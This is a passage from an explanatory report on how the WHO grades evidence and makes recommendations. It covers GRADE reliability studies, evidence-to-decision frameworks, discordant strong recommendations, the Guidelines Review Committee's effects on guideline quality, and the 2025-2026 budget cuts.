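Each step calls for judgment, so two raters may reach different levels from the same studies. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance, ratings by impression scored 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the working group members, so the specialists' impressions were no more consistent than the students'. With GRADE, agreement rose to 0.66 and 0.72. Everyone had completed two training exercises, and some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same evidence twice.

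Agreement was much lower when researchers applied GRADE to reviews from their own centre. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers rate the evidence in three reviews, on bronchiolitis, torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fracture. Their agreement score for overall certainty was 0.44 for the first review and 0.18 for the third. The score could not be calculated for the second, where they gave the same rating in 58% of cases. They mostly agreed about consistency, but their score for precision was about 0.2 in all three reviews. Often there was no pooled result, and so no interval to compare with a threshold, and some fields had no established threshold. The reviewers also disagreed about when to use the lowest rating, "very low", which some reserved for questions with no evidence at all.

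GRADE ratings seem fairly consistent when trained people receive a well-prepared question, but much less consistent when they must also choose the thresholds and work with studies that could not be pooled. Hartling and colleagues' reviewers worked before the 2017 definition, and the later guidance on thresholds addresses the step that gave them the most trouble. But a panel can follow that guidance only if it sets its thresholds before seeing the results.

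### Whether the ratings predict anything

Later studies should seldom overturn an estimate rated high. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested this with 50 sets of randomized trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated high. From these they made 160 incomplete sets, each limited to the trials that existed at an earlier point, such as the first four or six. Thirteen professional reviewers, working in pairs, rated the incomplete sets using a version of GRADE adapted for a US government programme, without knowing the final results. An early estimate counted as stable if its statistical significance did not change and its size stayed close to the final result.

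In a survey, 208 producers and users of systematic reviews expected at least 86% of high-certainty estimates to remain stable. The observed share was 71% or 76%, depending on how strictly Gartlehner and colleagues defined stability. Respondents expected no more than a third of very low certainty estimates to remain stable, but 54% did by the strictest definition. Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated how often someone using the ratings would correctly pick the stable estimate from a pair in which only one was stable. The result was between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss.

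Only 17 of the 160 sets received a high rating, so the shortfall among them is less alarming than it looks. If two or three more of those estimates had lasted, the share would have met expectations. The result for very low ratings is harder to interpret because every set came from a question that trials eventually answered well. The sample therefore left out evidence that never improved and treatments that nobody studied further after their early promise collapsed. That probably made the weak early evidence look more reliable than weak evidence usually is. Gartlehner and colleagues, two of whom belonged to the GRADE working group, concluded that many of the low ratings "appear to be too strict".

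Updates of ordinary Cochrane reviews give a more favorable picture of high ratings and a similar picture of the rest. Of 150 reviews that gained new data between 2016 and 2021, 29 began with high certainty, and 27 of those results kept their direction and level of statistical significance. The same was true of 76% of results that began with moderate certainty, 65% with low and 75% with very low. A high rating therefore seems to identify results that last. Readers can infer little about how likely a result is to change from which of the three lower ratings it has, and the standard definition of "very low", under which the true effect is likely to differ substantially from the estimate, is probably too pessimistic.

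### Core GRADE

By 2025 the working group and its members had published two decades of guidance across many journals, some of it repetitive or out of date. Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's originators, and other methodologists responded with Core GRADE, a series of seven papers in The BMJ. According to its introduction, *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025), the series is mainly for people who write systematic reviews, guidelines and health technology assessments. Core GRADE replaces much of the older discussion with flow charts. It also limits the thresholds to zero and the smallest important effect, because users had struggled with additional thresholds for moderate and large effects.

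*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader's response to Guyatt and colleagues on The BMJ's website, objected to GRADE as a whole. The writer argued that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to badly designed trials, and that doctors and patients don't always need a guideline to decide. The writer's main example was breast cancer screening, which a US task force recommends on the basis of about ten trials that the writer considers poorly controlled. The example is weak evidence against GRADE because, as the writer conceded, GRADE is not formally applied to that question. Anyone who shared this view of the trials could also use GRADE to rate them down for risk of bias. The objection is stronger against lenient raters, and Hartling and colleagues' results show how far two careful people can differ on risk of bias.

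The scope of the series is a bigger limitation for WHO. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) limits the series to comparisons of treatment options for individual patients, while WHO also advises governments on matters such as milk fortification. The working group has not formally endorsed Core GRADE and has launched its own official manual, the GRADE Book, which Cochrane (2025) describes as making major changes to the method based on decision thresholds. WHO's 2014 handbook is older than Core GRADE, the GRADE Book and the 2017 definition of certainty.

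## How evidence, values and feasibility combine into a recommendation

A certainty rating indicates how far a panel can trust an estimate of an effect, but the panel still has to decide what people should do. The strength of its recommendation need not match the rating. In its guideline on GLP-1 therapies, drugs that reduce appetite, WHO (2025) recommended them only conditionally for adults with obesity, despite moderate certainty about their effects. WHO's *Guidelines on lenacapavir for HIV prevention and testing strategies* (2025) strongly recommends rapid HIV tests for people on long-acting preventive injections, despite very low certainty in the evidence.

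Both panels may have been consistent. A country can be sure of a drug's benefit, as with ticagrelor, and still have better uses for the money. Another measure may be so cheap and safe that weak evidence of benefit is enough to justify using it. Such decisions also depend on what people value, what they can afford and what their clinics can manage.

### Strong, conditional and ungraded advice

WHO calls a recommendation strong when the panel is highly confident that an intervention's desirable effects clearly outweigh the undesirable ones. A recommendation is conditional ("weak" in older texts) when the panel is less sure of that balance, or expects values, preferences or resources to vary. A doctor can follow a strong recommendation with nearly every patient, but needs to discuss what the patient wants before following a conditional one.

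*GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues, 2016) points out that a health system either pays for a treatment or does not, although it can restrict who gets the treatment or pay for it only within research. WHO writes largely for ministries, so a conditional recommendation leaves much of the decision to them. Ministries also have to check whether a recommendation is labelled strong or conditional, because the wording may not show it. WHO wrote "may be used" about both the obesity drugs and the rapid tests.

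A panel can also decline to make a recommendation. Alonso-Coello and colleagues accept this when the advantages and disadvantages are almost evenly balanced or when any recommendation would be speculation, but not merely because patients would choose differently. Lack of evidence led the obesity panel to make no recommendation on how to stop treatment and the HIV panel to make none on self-testing for the injections.

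Good practice statements receive no grade. A panel may issue one if the advice is clear and essential, the net benefit is large, collecting direct evidence would take more effort than it is worth, and indirect evidence supports an explicit rationale. These statements suit advice that nobody would think of testing, such as telling patients about a drug's side effects, but panels can also use them to avoid grading. In the obesity guideline, one good practice statement calls for counselling on diet and exercise for people taking the drugs. A systematic review of such counselling had not shown that it made the drugs work better. The panel said counselling is a foundation of obesity care whether or not it adds to a drug's effect, and considered a GRADE assessment unnecessary. The panel may be right about counselling, but it already had the review, so the effort of collecting evidence was a poor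 reason to skip grading.

### Twelve criteria, filled in for one recommendation

An evidence-to-decision framework is a table that requires a panel to judge each consideration separately before making a recommendation. The GRADE working group developed the current version in a project funded by the European Union. The framework begins with the question in PICO form. For each criterion, a technical team summarises the research, and the panel records its judgment along with any assumptions, votes or other information it used. The framework ends with the recommendation, the reasons for it, and notes on implementation, monitoring and further research.

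The panel must also state whose perspective it takes. Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues (2016), in a companion article on clinical guidelines, use the example of dabigatran, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Unlike the older drug warfarin, it does not require frequent blood tests, and a well-insured patient may choose it for that reason alone. But treating 66,000 patients with dabigatran instead of warfarin would cost a national health service an estimated €30 million more a year, so a panel taking the health service's perspective might limit the drug to people whose condition warfarin controls badly.

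Recommendations made from a population perspective are based on 12 criteria. The table gives the WHO panel's judgments on the drugs liraglutide, semaglutide and tirzepatide as long-term treatment for adults with obesity.

| Criterion | Effect on a recommendation | The panel's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of the problem | A serious problem favours action | Yes |
| Desirable effects | Larger benefits count in favour | Liraglutide small, semaglutide moderate or large, tirzepatide moderate |
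| Undesirable effects | Larger harms and burdens count against | Small; for tirzepatide, small or uncertain |
| Certainty about effects | Low certainty makes a strong recommendation less likely | Moderate; for tirzepatide, low or moderate |
| Values | Varied or unknown values favour a conditional recommendation | Possibly important variability |
| Balance of effects | Combines the four judgments above | Favours or probably favours each drug |
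| Resources required | Higher costs count against | Large, uncertain or varying |
| Certainty about resources | Matters if cost is critical to the decision | No data presented |
| Cost-effectiveness | Poor value for money counts against | Probably favours the drugs, probably favours no drugs, varies or uncertain |
| Equity | Narrowing inequities counts in favour | Probably reduced, probably increased or varies |
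| Acceptability | Likely objections count against | Yes or probably yes |
| Feasibility | Practical barriers count against | Yes or probably yes |

The judgments about effects already involve values. In a survey, panel members rated weight the most important outcome (8.0 on average) and mortality the least important of the five they considered critical (6.8). Nausea, vomiting and similar problems affect up to half of patients, but they usually stop when treatment ends, and the panel called the undesirable effects small.

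The overall certainty rating was higher than GRADE normally allows, because GRADE usually caps it at the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. The evidence on mortality had very low certainty for liraglutide and tirzepatide, and the evidence on adverse events had low or very low certainty for semaglutide, so none of the three drugs would have qualified for "moderate" under the usual rule. The panel voted on liraglutide's rating, taking into account doctors' longer experience with the drug, so expert judgment affected the rating of the evidence as well as the decision that followed.

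On values, the panel concluded from interviews and other qualitative studies that expectations about weight loss differ widely between people and cultures. Alonso-Coello and colleagues give a starker example, adapted from a WHO recommendation on bedaquiline, a drug for tuberculosis that resists the main treatments. In the limited data, 10 more patients per 100 died with the drug than without it, with an interval from 0 to 89 more. Someone with other options would probably refuse that risk, but someone whose infection resisted most drugs might accept it. The bedaquiline panel could not agree on the balance and voted 10 to 4, with two abstentions, that the benefits outweighed the harms. It then recommended the drug conditionally, and only for patients whose doctors could not put together an effective standard regimen.

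WHO did no formal review of the economic evidence for the obesity drugs. Instead the panel, which included a health economist, judged costs by consensus. Its verdicts on cost-effectiveness and equity each cover every possible answer. That is honest for a global guideline, because prices and access to clinics differ so much between countries, but it leaves each ministry to do its own analysis. Prices also affected which drugs the panel included. The panel kept liraglutide partly because it is already registered and cheaper in many poorer countries, and because the panel hoped more competition would lower prices.

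Feasibility matters differently to clinicians and policymakers. Clinicians have little use for a strong recommendation they cannot carry out, but the same recommendation may give policymakers a reason to remove the barrier. The obesity panel judged the drugs feasible or probably feasible to use in many settings. However, *WHO issues global guideline on the use of GLP-1 medicines*, published by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists inadequately prepared health systems among the reasons the recommendation was conditional.

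No formula turns the 12 judgments into a recommendation. Several members of the obesity panel wanted a strong one. Before looking at any evidence, the panel had agreed to accept a 60% majority if it could not reach consensus, but everyone eventually accepted a conditional recommendation because of the shortage of long-term data (the trials lasted a median of 52 weeks), the variation in expectations, the cost and the uncertain effect on equity. Some researchers would prefer a mathematical model that scores and weights each criterion. Alonso-Coello and colleagues reply that few organisations could afford to build such models and that the models also have many uncertainties. A single score would also make it harder to see where members disagreed.

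### WHO-INTEGRATE

The standard framework grew out of clinical guidelines, but much of WHO's advice concerns laws, schools or whole health systems. *The WHO-INTEGRATE evidence to decision framework version 1.0* (Rehfuess, Stratil and colleagues, 2019) therefore presents an alternative, designed for WHO, that starts from the organisation's own norms and values. It has six criteria: the balance of health benefits and harms; human rights and sociocultural acceptability; health equity, equality and non-discrimination; societal implications; financial and economic considerations; and feasibility and health system considerations. Panels consider the quality of the evidence for all six.

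WHO-INTEGRATE gives rights more attention than the standard framework, which treats personal autonomy as one detail of acceptability. Even if a population accepted compulsory treatment of a small group, for example, the panel would still have to ask whether the treatment violated that group's rights. The criterion on societal implications covers effects outside health, so a panel considering school closures during an epidemic would have to weigh the lost education as well as the infections prevented.

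*Advancing the WHO-INTEGRATE Framework as a Tool for Evidence-Informed, Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* reports what nine experts on WHO guidelines and 40 health decision-makers in Brazil, Germany, Nepal and Uganda thought of the framework during its development. Most liked its breadth, especially on equity, acceptability and society. Some guideline developers doubted that it improved on current practice and worried about applying so many criteria. WHO has since used it for guidelines on parenting programmes, and *Applying the WHO-INTEGRATE evidence-to-decision framework in the development of WHO guidelines* describes the experience as useful but challenging. A broader framework also needs research on more subjects, and panels already lack research for several criteria in the standard framework.

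### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE advises panels against strong recommendations when certainty is low or very low. Methodologists call a recommendation that breaks this rule discordant. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014), by Alexander and colleagues, covered the 116 guidelines WHO produced from 2007 to 2012. In 43 of them, panels had used GRADE to rate both certainty and strength. Those 43 contained 456 recommendations, of which 289 were strong, and 55.5% of the strong ones had only low or very low certainty evidence behind them. (As a share of all 456, the figure is 35%.)

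GRADE allows exceptions in which a panel can make a strong recommendation despite low confidence in the evidence. *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for the guideline-writing software MAGICapp, reproduces Guyatt's table of five situations in which a panel would have little to regret if later research proved it wrong.

| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
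|---|---|---|
| A condition threatens life, and a treatment with tolerable harms may reduce deaths | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian influenza, which WHO recommended on indirect evidence from seasonal influenza |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for a form of lung scarring |
| Two options seem to work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper option | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy for an early lymphoma linked to a stomach bacterium |
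| Two options are known to work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Against the option that may be more harmful | Newer anti-clotting pills in pregnancy |
| The intervention might cause catastrophic harm | Against the intervention | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

The recommendation on rapid HIV tests arguably belongs in the third row. WHO recommended them because they cost less than laboratory methods, cause fewer delays and let people start the injections the same day. But they can miss a very recent infection, so they may not work as well.

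In 2016, Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, sorted the 160 discordant recommendations from 2007–2012. Only 25 fitted one of the five situations. Another 33 rested on evidence that the panels should have rated as moderate or high certainty. A further 29 were good practice statements, and the remaining 73 should have been conditional. The 55.5% figure therefore overstates how often panels were too forceful. Those 73 still make up about a quarter of all the strong recommendations, though that count depends on the reviewers' own reading of the evidence.

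The researchers then asked panel members for their reasons. According to *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016), some members doubted that conditional recommendations had any value or feared that countries would ignore them. Others cited political considerations, or were sure that an intervention worked even though they had rated the evidence for it as low. Some had limited understanding of GRADE.

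The fear that conditional recommendations will be ignored has some basis. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that countries adopt WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. In *Going into the black box* (Ingold, Gomez and colleagues, 2024), people involved in WHO guidelines say that donors may not pay for something WHO recommends only conditionally.

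### Poor discipline or reasonable caution

Ireland's national guidelines support the more forgiving explanation. Chong and colleagues found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations were discordant, including 18 for which the panels had no studies at all. Of the other 78, about seven in ten fitted one of the five situations, usually a threat to life. Half of the eight guidelines dealt with emergencies, where trials are hard to run and waiting can be fatal. But none of the guidelines named the situation that justified its advice, so readers had to work it out.

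American guidelines on heart disease and cancer look worse. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared recommendations that panels labelled "consensus based" with those labelled "evidence based", where both rested on low-quality evidence. In the heart guidelines, 56% of the consensus recommendations were strong without fitting any of the five situations, compared with 31% of the evidence-based ones. In the cancer guidelines, the figures were 25% and 9%. Panels generally turned to consensus where evidence was thinnest, which may explain part of the gap.

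Caution explains the direction of the advice less well. Three of the five situations lead to a recommendation against something, but in the American heart guidelines, 113 of the 115 strong recommendations that panels reached by consensus on low-quality evidence favoured an intervention. Panels worried about doing harm would surely have advised against more than two interventions.

Poor discipline better explains the discordant recommendations in WHO's early GRADE guidelines. The five situations account for 25 of the 160 cases, and several of the reasons panel members gave were more about getting governments to act than avoiding regret. That motive is understandable, but if panels call advice strong to get it adopted, ministries can't tell from the label how sure the panel was, and they may spend scarce money on something that deserved a local debate. Panels could separate the defensible cases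 from the rest by adding a line to each discordant recommendation naming the situation that applies.

### Expert judgment where research runs out

As a WHO staff member, Ingold could attend meetings closed to outside researchers. Ingold and colleagues observed 16 of them during the 2019 update of WHO's HIV testing guideline and interviewed 13 participants. The guideline had four systematic reviews, on self-testing, testing through people's social networks, ways of encouraging people to test, and a laboratory technique. The review plans focused on whether each approach worked. In two reviews, the reviewers found randomized trials and did not look for other evidence, although a trial may provide little information about why people accept a test or what a national programme would cost.

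The panel met in Geneva for two days that August to decide its recommendations. Values, costs, equity and feasibility strongly influenced the discussion, but they were the subjects with the least research. One interviewee called them "the least developed areas of the review and the least rigorously done". The members filled the gaps with their own knowledge and opinions. Some of this knowledge was valuable, since people who had run testing programmes raised practical problems the reviewers had not thought of.

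The panel's ranking of outcomes made the shortage of evidence worse. Members gave high priority to some outcomes for which the reviewers found little or no evidence. The reviewers then presented only the high-priority outcomes, so the discussion left out the evidence they had on others.

The choice of panel members matters more when their experience decides the recommendation. One interviewee thought that two panels could make different recommendations from the same evidence. Ingold and colleagues found no formal, transparent process for choosing panel members at WHO. Staff had heard of other groups leaving out people they considered difficult, though the HIV team deliberately sought a range of regions and views. Training was also limited, and one member described "some sort of crash training" in GRADE.

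This was one guideline, and an update of an existing one. Interviewees may also have been guarded with a WHO colleague, although those who had worked on other WHO guidelines described some of the same problems there. The 2025 obesity guideline offers a partial check. WHO had a review of qualitative research on values, acceptability and equity, and the World Obesity Federation helped to survey patients and health workers. Panel members therefore had research on several subjects that the HIV testing reviews had neglected. They still relied on their own judgment about costs, as many WHO experts did before 2007, but readers can now see the gap in the published table, which lists certainty about resources as "No data presented".

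## Measured effects of the committee on quality, speed and cost

By 2025, the Guidelines Review Committee had existed for about 18 years. Researchers have studied its effects mainly by examining documents and interviewing WHO staff. Such studies can show that guidelines became better documented, but it is harder to show that the committee caused the improvement, and harder still to show that WHO's advice became more accurate.

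### What AGREE II measures

The main before-and-after comparison used AGREE II, a checklist for appraising guidelines. An international group of guideline developers and researchers produced the original AGREE checklist in 2003 and revised it in 2009. According to *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II*, a 2013 review found 40 guideline appraisal tools, and appraisers use AGREE II most.

The checklist has 23 items in six domains. Raters score each item from 1, when the information is missing or poor, to 7, when it is exceptional. They then add up the scores in each domain and convert the total to a percentage:

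domain score = (total − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

The domain "rigour of development" has eight items, so the total from two raters can range from 16 to 112. If both give every item a 5, the total is 80 and the score is (80 − 16) ÷ (112 − 16), or 67%. A score of 67% therefore means an average rating of 5 out of 7, not that the guideline passed two-thirds of the checks.

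AGREE II scores depend mostly on what developers write down. A team that searched the literature thoroughly will score badly if it never described the search, and a guideline with wrong advice can score well if its developers described a sound procedure. *Treatment Guidelines for PTSD* points out that AGREE II also has no agreed pass mark. *What are the core recommendations for gout management* set its own, 60% in the three domains its reviewers considered most important.

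The number of items behind each score varies too. *A review of the quality of current diabetes clinical practice guidelines* lists eight for rigour but only two for editorial independence, which covers funding and conflicts of interest. Adding a paragraph or two on those subjects can therefore raise a guideline's editorial independence score considerably.

### Ten guidelines before and ten after

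Sinclair and colleagues began with the 17 committee-approved guidelines that WHO published online in 2010. They skipped 2008 and 2009 because most guidelines from those years were already in progress when WHO set up the committee. More than half of the 17 came from two departments, HIV and tuberculosis, so the researchers picked one guideline at random from each of the nine departments and added a second HIV guideline, the only one about diagnosis. They matched each of these ten with a guideline that the same department had published on a similar subject between 2003 and 2008. In five pairs, the older document was an earlier edition of the newer one. At least two trained raters scored each guideline independently.

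| Domain (items) | What raters look for | Older guidelines, mean % | Approved guidelines, mean % | Range of change across pairs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose (3) | Aim, questions, intended readers | 62.2 | 80.4 | −3 to +39 |
| Stakeholder involvement (3) | Whether users and people affected had a say | 49.8 | 61.2 | −33 to +47 |
| Rigour of development (8) | How developers found and judged evidence and reached their advice | 30.7 | 68.3 | −26 to +76 |
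| Clarity of presentation (3) | Language, structure and format | 60.9 | 78.2 | −47 to +52 |
| Applicability (4) | Barriers, resources and help with implementation | 49.1 | 61.6 | −22 to +65 |
| Editorial independence (2) | Declaration and handling of conflicts of interest | 20.9 | 73.6 | −21 to +92 |

The average rating for rigour rose from just under 3 out of 7 to just over 5. In most pairs, the older guideline had almost no methods section, while the newer one had a fairly complete one. Stakeholder involvement and applicability improved least and ended with the lowest scores. These two domains matter to ministries because they cover whether users had input and whether the document helps a country act on the advice.

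Results varied widely between pairs. Seven pairs improved substantially on almost every criterion, while three improved little or got worse. Those three pulled the mean gain in rigour down to 37.6 points, compared with a median of 53.5. In one pair, rigour fell by 26 points even though the committee had approved the newer guideline.

The raters knew when each guideline had appeared and may have favoured the newer ones. Sinclair and colleagues reply that the changes were large and concerned things that are easy to identify. That is persuasive for a missing methods section, but less so for clarity, which depends more on a rater's taste. The study also compared only ten pairs of guidelines, and all the newer ones came from a single year, so it provides little evidence about what happened later.

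Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) covered the following years in a larger study, *Using RIGHT (Reporting Items for Practice Guidelines in Healthcare)*. They checked 182 guidelines that the committee approved up to the end of 2017 against RIGHT, a list of items a guideline should report, and recorded only whether each item was present. On average, the guidelines reported 25 of 34 items, and the share rose over the decade. Sets of Croatian and European guidelines checked by other researchers reported fewer than half.

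WHO's guidelines named the considerations behind a recommendation more often than they gave sources for the information. Wang and colleagues found that 94% mentioned costs or resources, but only 37% gave a source for the data. For people's values and preferences, the figures were 81% and 18%. Most guidelines (82%) named their funders, but only a quarter explained what the funders had done. Only two of the 182 guidelines mentioned their own limitations.

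### Whether the committee caused the improvement

WHO's documents might have improved without the committee. The Lancet study had embarrassed the organisation, more methodologists were joining its panels, and health researchers in general were paying more attention to how they reported their work. Wang and colleagues say the reasons for the improvement are unclear. They could not separate the possible causes because the committee had approved every guideline in their sample.

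Sinclair and colleagues had no control group either, but they found three recent documents that had not gone through the committee. Two had bypassed it, and the developers of the third had a formal waiver. All three scored about as badly as the older guidelines. If a general change in habits explained the improvement, these documents should have scored better too. But three documents is a small sample, and a department that avoids the committee may already care less about methods.

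In April 2012, Sinclair and colleagues interviewed 20 staff, including ten department directors. Many described the committee as a major force behind the change, though some said their departments had used systematic methods long before. The committee's secretariat helped to choose the interviewees and was told to include opponents. It appears to have done so, since one director called the process a "monstrous bureaucracy". Others had feared the "guideline police" at first but had come to value the committee's help.

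Gopinathan and Hoffman (2018), in *Institutionalising an evidence-informed approach to guideline development*, heard similar views in 35 interviews with senior staff in 2016. Only 16 of the interviewees knew the guideline process in depth, though most had worked at WHO since before the reform and could compare the two periods. Several said the committee had made WHO's advice easier to defend, especially against industry. One had answered letters of complaint by citing the committee's approval and the panel's vetting for conflicts of interest. This helps WHO, but it would be just as useful for defending a mistaken recommendation. Interviewees may have wanted to present their employer well, but some were openly critical, and one thought WHO had "swung the pendulum too far".

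The committee's own records provide more direct evidence. *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines* (Porgo, Ferri and Norris, 2018) covers every standard guideline and proposal that departments submitted for the first time between 2014 and 2017.

| First submission | Approved | Approved on condition of changes | Not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 proposals | 38 (45%) | 32 (38%) | 15 (18%) |
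| 88 finished guidelines | 23 (26%) | 37 (42%) | 28 (32%) |

The committee asked for changes to about three-quarters of the finished guidelines. It found problems with the recommendations in all of these, most often an unclear reason for calling them strong or conditional. Most also had an unsuitable literature search or described the search inadequately. The problem common to all the proposals was the choice or description of the people who would work on the guideline. A department can correct this at the planning stage, but not after the panel has made its recommendations.

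By January 2018, 58 of the 65 guidelines that needed changes had passed. Porgo and colleagues did not compare the first and final versions, so it is unknown how much the revisions improved them. The share of submissions that passed first time did not clearly rise over the four years. Departments may have been slow to learn, or the committee may have become stricter after WHO issued a more demanding handbook in December 2014. With so few submissions a year, the researchers could also have missed a real trend. All three had ties to WHO, and Norris was in charge of guideline quality there, but their finding that most guidelines fail at first is unflattering to WHO.

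The committee probably caused much of the change in WHO's documents, because it asks for the sections that count toward AGREE II and RIGHT scores and can block publication. The higher scores are therefore weaker evidence of quality, since departments had good reason to supply whatever the committee would check.

### Whether the advice became more correct

Nobody appears to have tested whether WHO's advice became more correct. Researchers could compare recommendations from before and after 2007 with later evidence, much as Antman and colleagues compared textbook advice with trials of heart attack treatments. This would be difficult because WHO's panels have taken on different questions since 2007, later research has settled only some of them, and a recommendation that is reasonable in one country can be wasteful in another.

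The use of systematic reviews is an indirect reason to expect better advice. The heart attack experts often made mistakes without them, and 86% of the guidelines in Wang and colleagues' sample reported that systematic reviews supported their recommendations.

The 73 unjustified strong recommendations from 2007–2012 are a reason for caution, because the committee was already working for most of that time. A guideline can score well on rigour and still contain stronger advice than the evidence supports.

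### Ways around the committee

On paper, WHO's internal rules give departments few ways to avoid the committee. Even the report of an expert meeting counts as a guideline if it contains recommendations. One of the few exemptions is for temporary recommendations that the Director-General issues under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on cross-border health threats.

Some departments continued to avoid the committee. Its representatives told Sinclair and colleagues that some departments ignored the procedure, while others sometimes called a guideline a policy brief or a meeting report. This relabelling resembled the earlier practice of holding a "technical consultation". Four years later, a staff member described to Gopinathan and Hoffman the temptation to frame a document "so that it doesn't really sound like a WHO guideline". The same person thought that departments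 working without oversight made worse recommendations.

Some of this was unintentional. WHO's scientific and technical advisory groups mainly advise its programmes on strategy, but several interviewees said these groups sometimes issued recommendations that should have gone through the formal process.

Nobody has published a count of such documents. Before the reform, directors estimated that their departments produced about 180 reports with recommendations a year. The list that Wang and colleagues obtained from the committee had 239 approved records for the committee's entire first decade. The gap is large, but it doesn't measure evasion, because many of the earlier reports may have repeated existing advice and a single modern guideline can replace several old ones. Counts also depend on what people include. Ingold and colleagues cite more than 290 guidelines for 2020 and 2021 alone.

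Some of the people Sinclair and colleagues interviewed said that mismanagement had nearly brought the committee down in late 2010 and 2011, but the published account gives no details. Approvals evidently continued, because Wang and colleagues' sample includes 24 guidelines from 2011 and 19 from 2012, compared with 14 from 2010. Sinclair and colleagues still described the committee as fragile in 2013.

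### Time and money

According to WHO's *Introduction to guidelines* (2023), a standard guideline takes six months to two years. In an emergency, WHO can produce an emergency interim guideline in days or weeks, which is even faster than rapid advice. This type of guideline has a narrow scope and a short life, and WHO may base it on indirect evidence or existing guidelines as well as expert opinion.

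The committee itself accounts for little of this time. When it withheld full approval, the median delay was two months for a proposal and one to two months for a finished guideline, usually with one resubmission. A department denied full approval at both stages would typically lose three or four months. If the committee asks only for small changes, its chair and secretariat can clear the revised text within two or three days, without waiting for the next monthly meeting. But seven of the 19 documents still unapproved in January 2018 dated from 2016 or earlier, although departments may have abandoned some of them.

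The systematic reviews that the committee requires probably take far longer than its meetings. Nobody seems to have measured how long WHO's guidelines took before 2007, so we cannot say how much the reform slowed them. The two-day malaria consultation that Oxman and colleagues described was quicker than anything a department could do now outside an emergency.

WHO does not appear to have published what its guidelines cost. The nearest figure is the 2012 handbook's planning minimum of US$300,000, now 14 years old. One of Gopinathan and Hoffman's interviewees said the process "costs time and money", but neither interview study gave an amount. A full account would also include WHO salaries, the committee's time and the unpaid work of panel members. Without that account, nobody can say whether the reform was good value, or whether a cheaper rule, such as a compulsory methods section, would have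 brought most of the improvement.

### The budget cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave WHO. WHO's *Executive Overview* of its results for 2024–2025 reports that it cut its 2026–2027 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. According to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*, WHO's workforce fell by almost 10% in 2025, to 8,569, and a restructuring cut headquarters departments from 67 to 36. The restructuring therefore affects the people who run WHO's guidelines.

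WHO says it protected its "normative functions", which include writing guidelines. It has also found money for a three-year project called Guidelines 2.0, which will replace occasional large updates with "living" guidelines. Staff will watch for new research on the most important questions, and WHO will update a recommendation online as soon as the evidence changes.

The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, doubts that the funding matches the promise. In May 2026, CGD's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* reported a 16% budget cut at headquarters, larger than the cuts in regional and country offices. A year earlier, eight of the ten budget items that governments ranked highest mentioned direct support to countries, according to CGD's *A Lean World Health Organization for the Global Good*. CGD wants WHO to concentrate on global work, so it sees cuts at headquarters as a failure.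 Headquarters does much besides guidelines, so its overall cut does not show how much funding guideline work has lost.

WHO does not seem to have published how many guideline projects it has cancelled or how many guideline staff it has lost. It is still issuing guidelines, including updated ones on opioid dependence and overdose, announced in April 2026. But a standard guideline can take two years, so those that appear in 2026 may have begun before the cuts. A fall in output might not show until 2027 or later.

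Even small staff cuts can disrupt guideline work. In 2012, some senior staff admitted to Sinclair and colleagues that their progress had depended on one or two highly skilled people in their department, and many departments looked to an overstretched committee for technical help. A department that loses those people still has to meet the same requirements, so it has more reason to call its next guideline a policy brief. WHO reports that it now relies on fewer staff for complex tasks and has less oversight of "secondary or niche" areas of health. Raul Thomas, an assistant director-general, said staff believed they had to "deliver the same results with a reduced workforce", according to Health Policy Watch's *Operational risks amidst WHO cuts*.

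The cuts may also affect the evidence. WHO has stopped leading some clinical trials on tuberculosis and newborn health, though it will still help set standards for trials. Unless others take over that research, future panels on those subjects could have fewer studies to work with.

Guidelines are a small part of WHO's spending. At the 2012 minimum cost per guideline, 20 a year would cost $6 million, or about 0.3% of the reduced annual budget. But WHO can move very little of its money to where it is needed. Think Global Health reports that only 8% of the voluntary contributions that supported WHO's programme budget in 2025 were flexible, and donors had earmarked the rest. A guideline on a subject that interests a donor may therefore go ahead while one on a neglected subject waits, a concern Prescrire raised in 2007.

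Living guidelines could make the problem worse, because someone has to keep checking for new research after the three-year project ends. WHO spent 10% more than it received in 2025, and CGD expects further cuts.

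## Expert opinion, models and mechanisms as evidence

A panel that finds few or no studies on its question usually still has to give advice. It can ask experts what they have seen, calculate the likely results with a mathematical model, or reason from what biologists know about the body. WHO's 2023 supplement on criteria for evidence covers such choices, and under it the same scientific principles apply whenever a panel includes or excludes a type of study, a single study or data from a particular source. To decide how far to trust the evidence they include, panels rely on GRADE, whose developers treat opinion, models and mechanisms quite differently from one another.

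### Expert opinion and expert evidence

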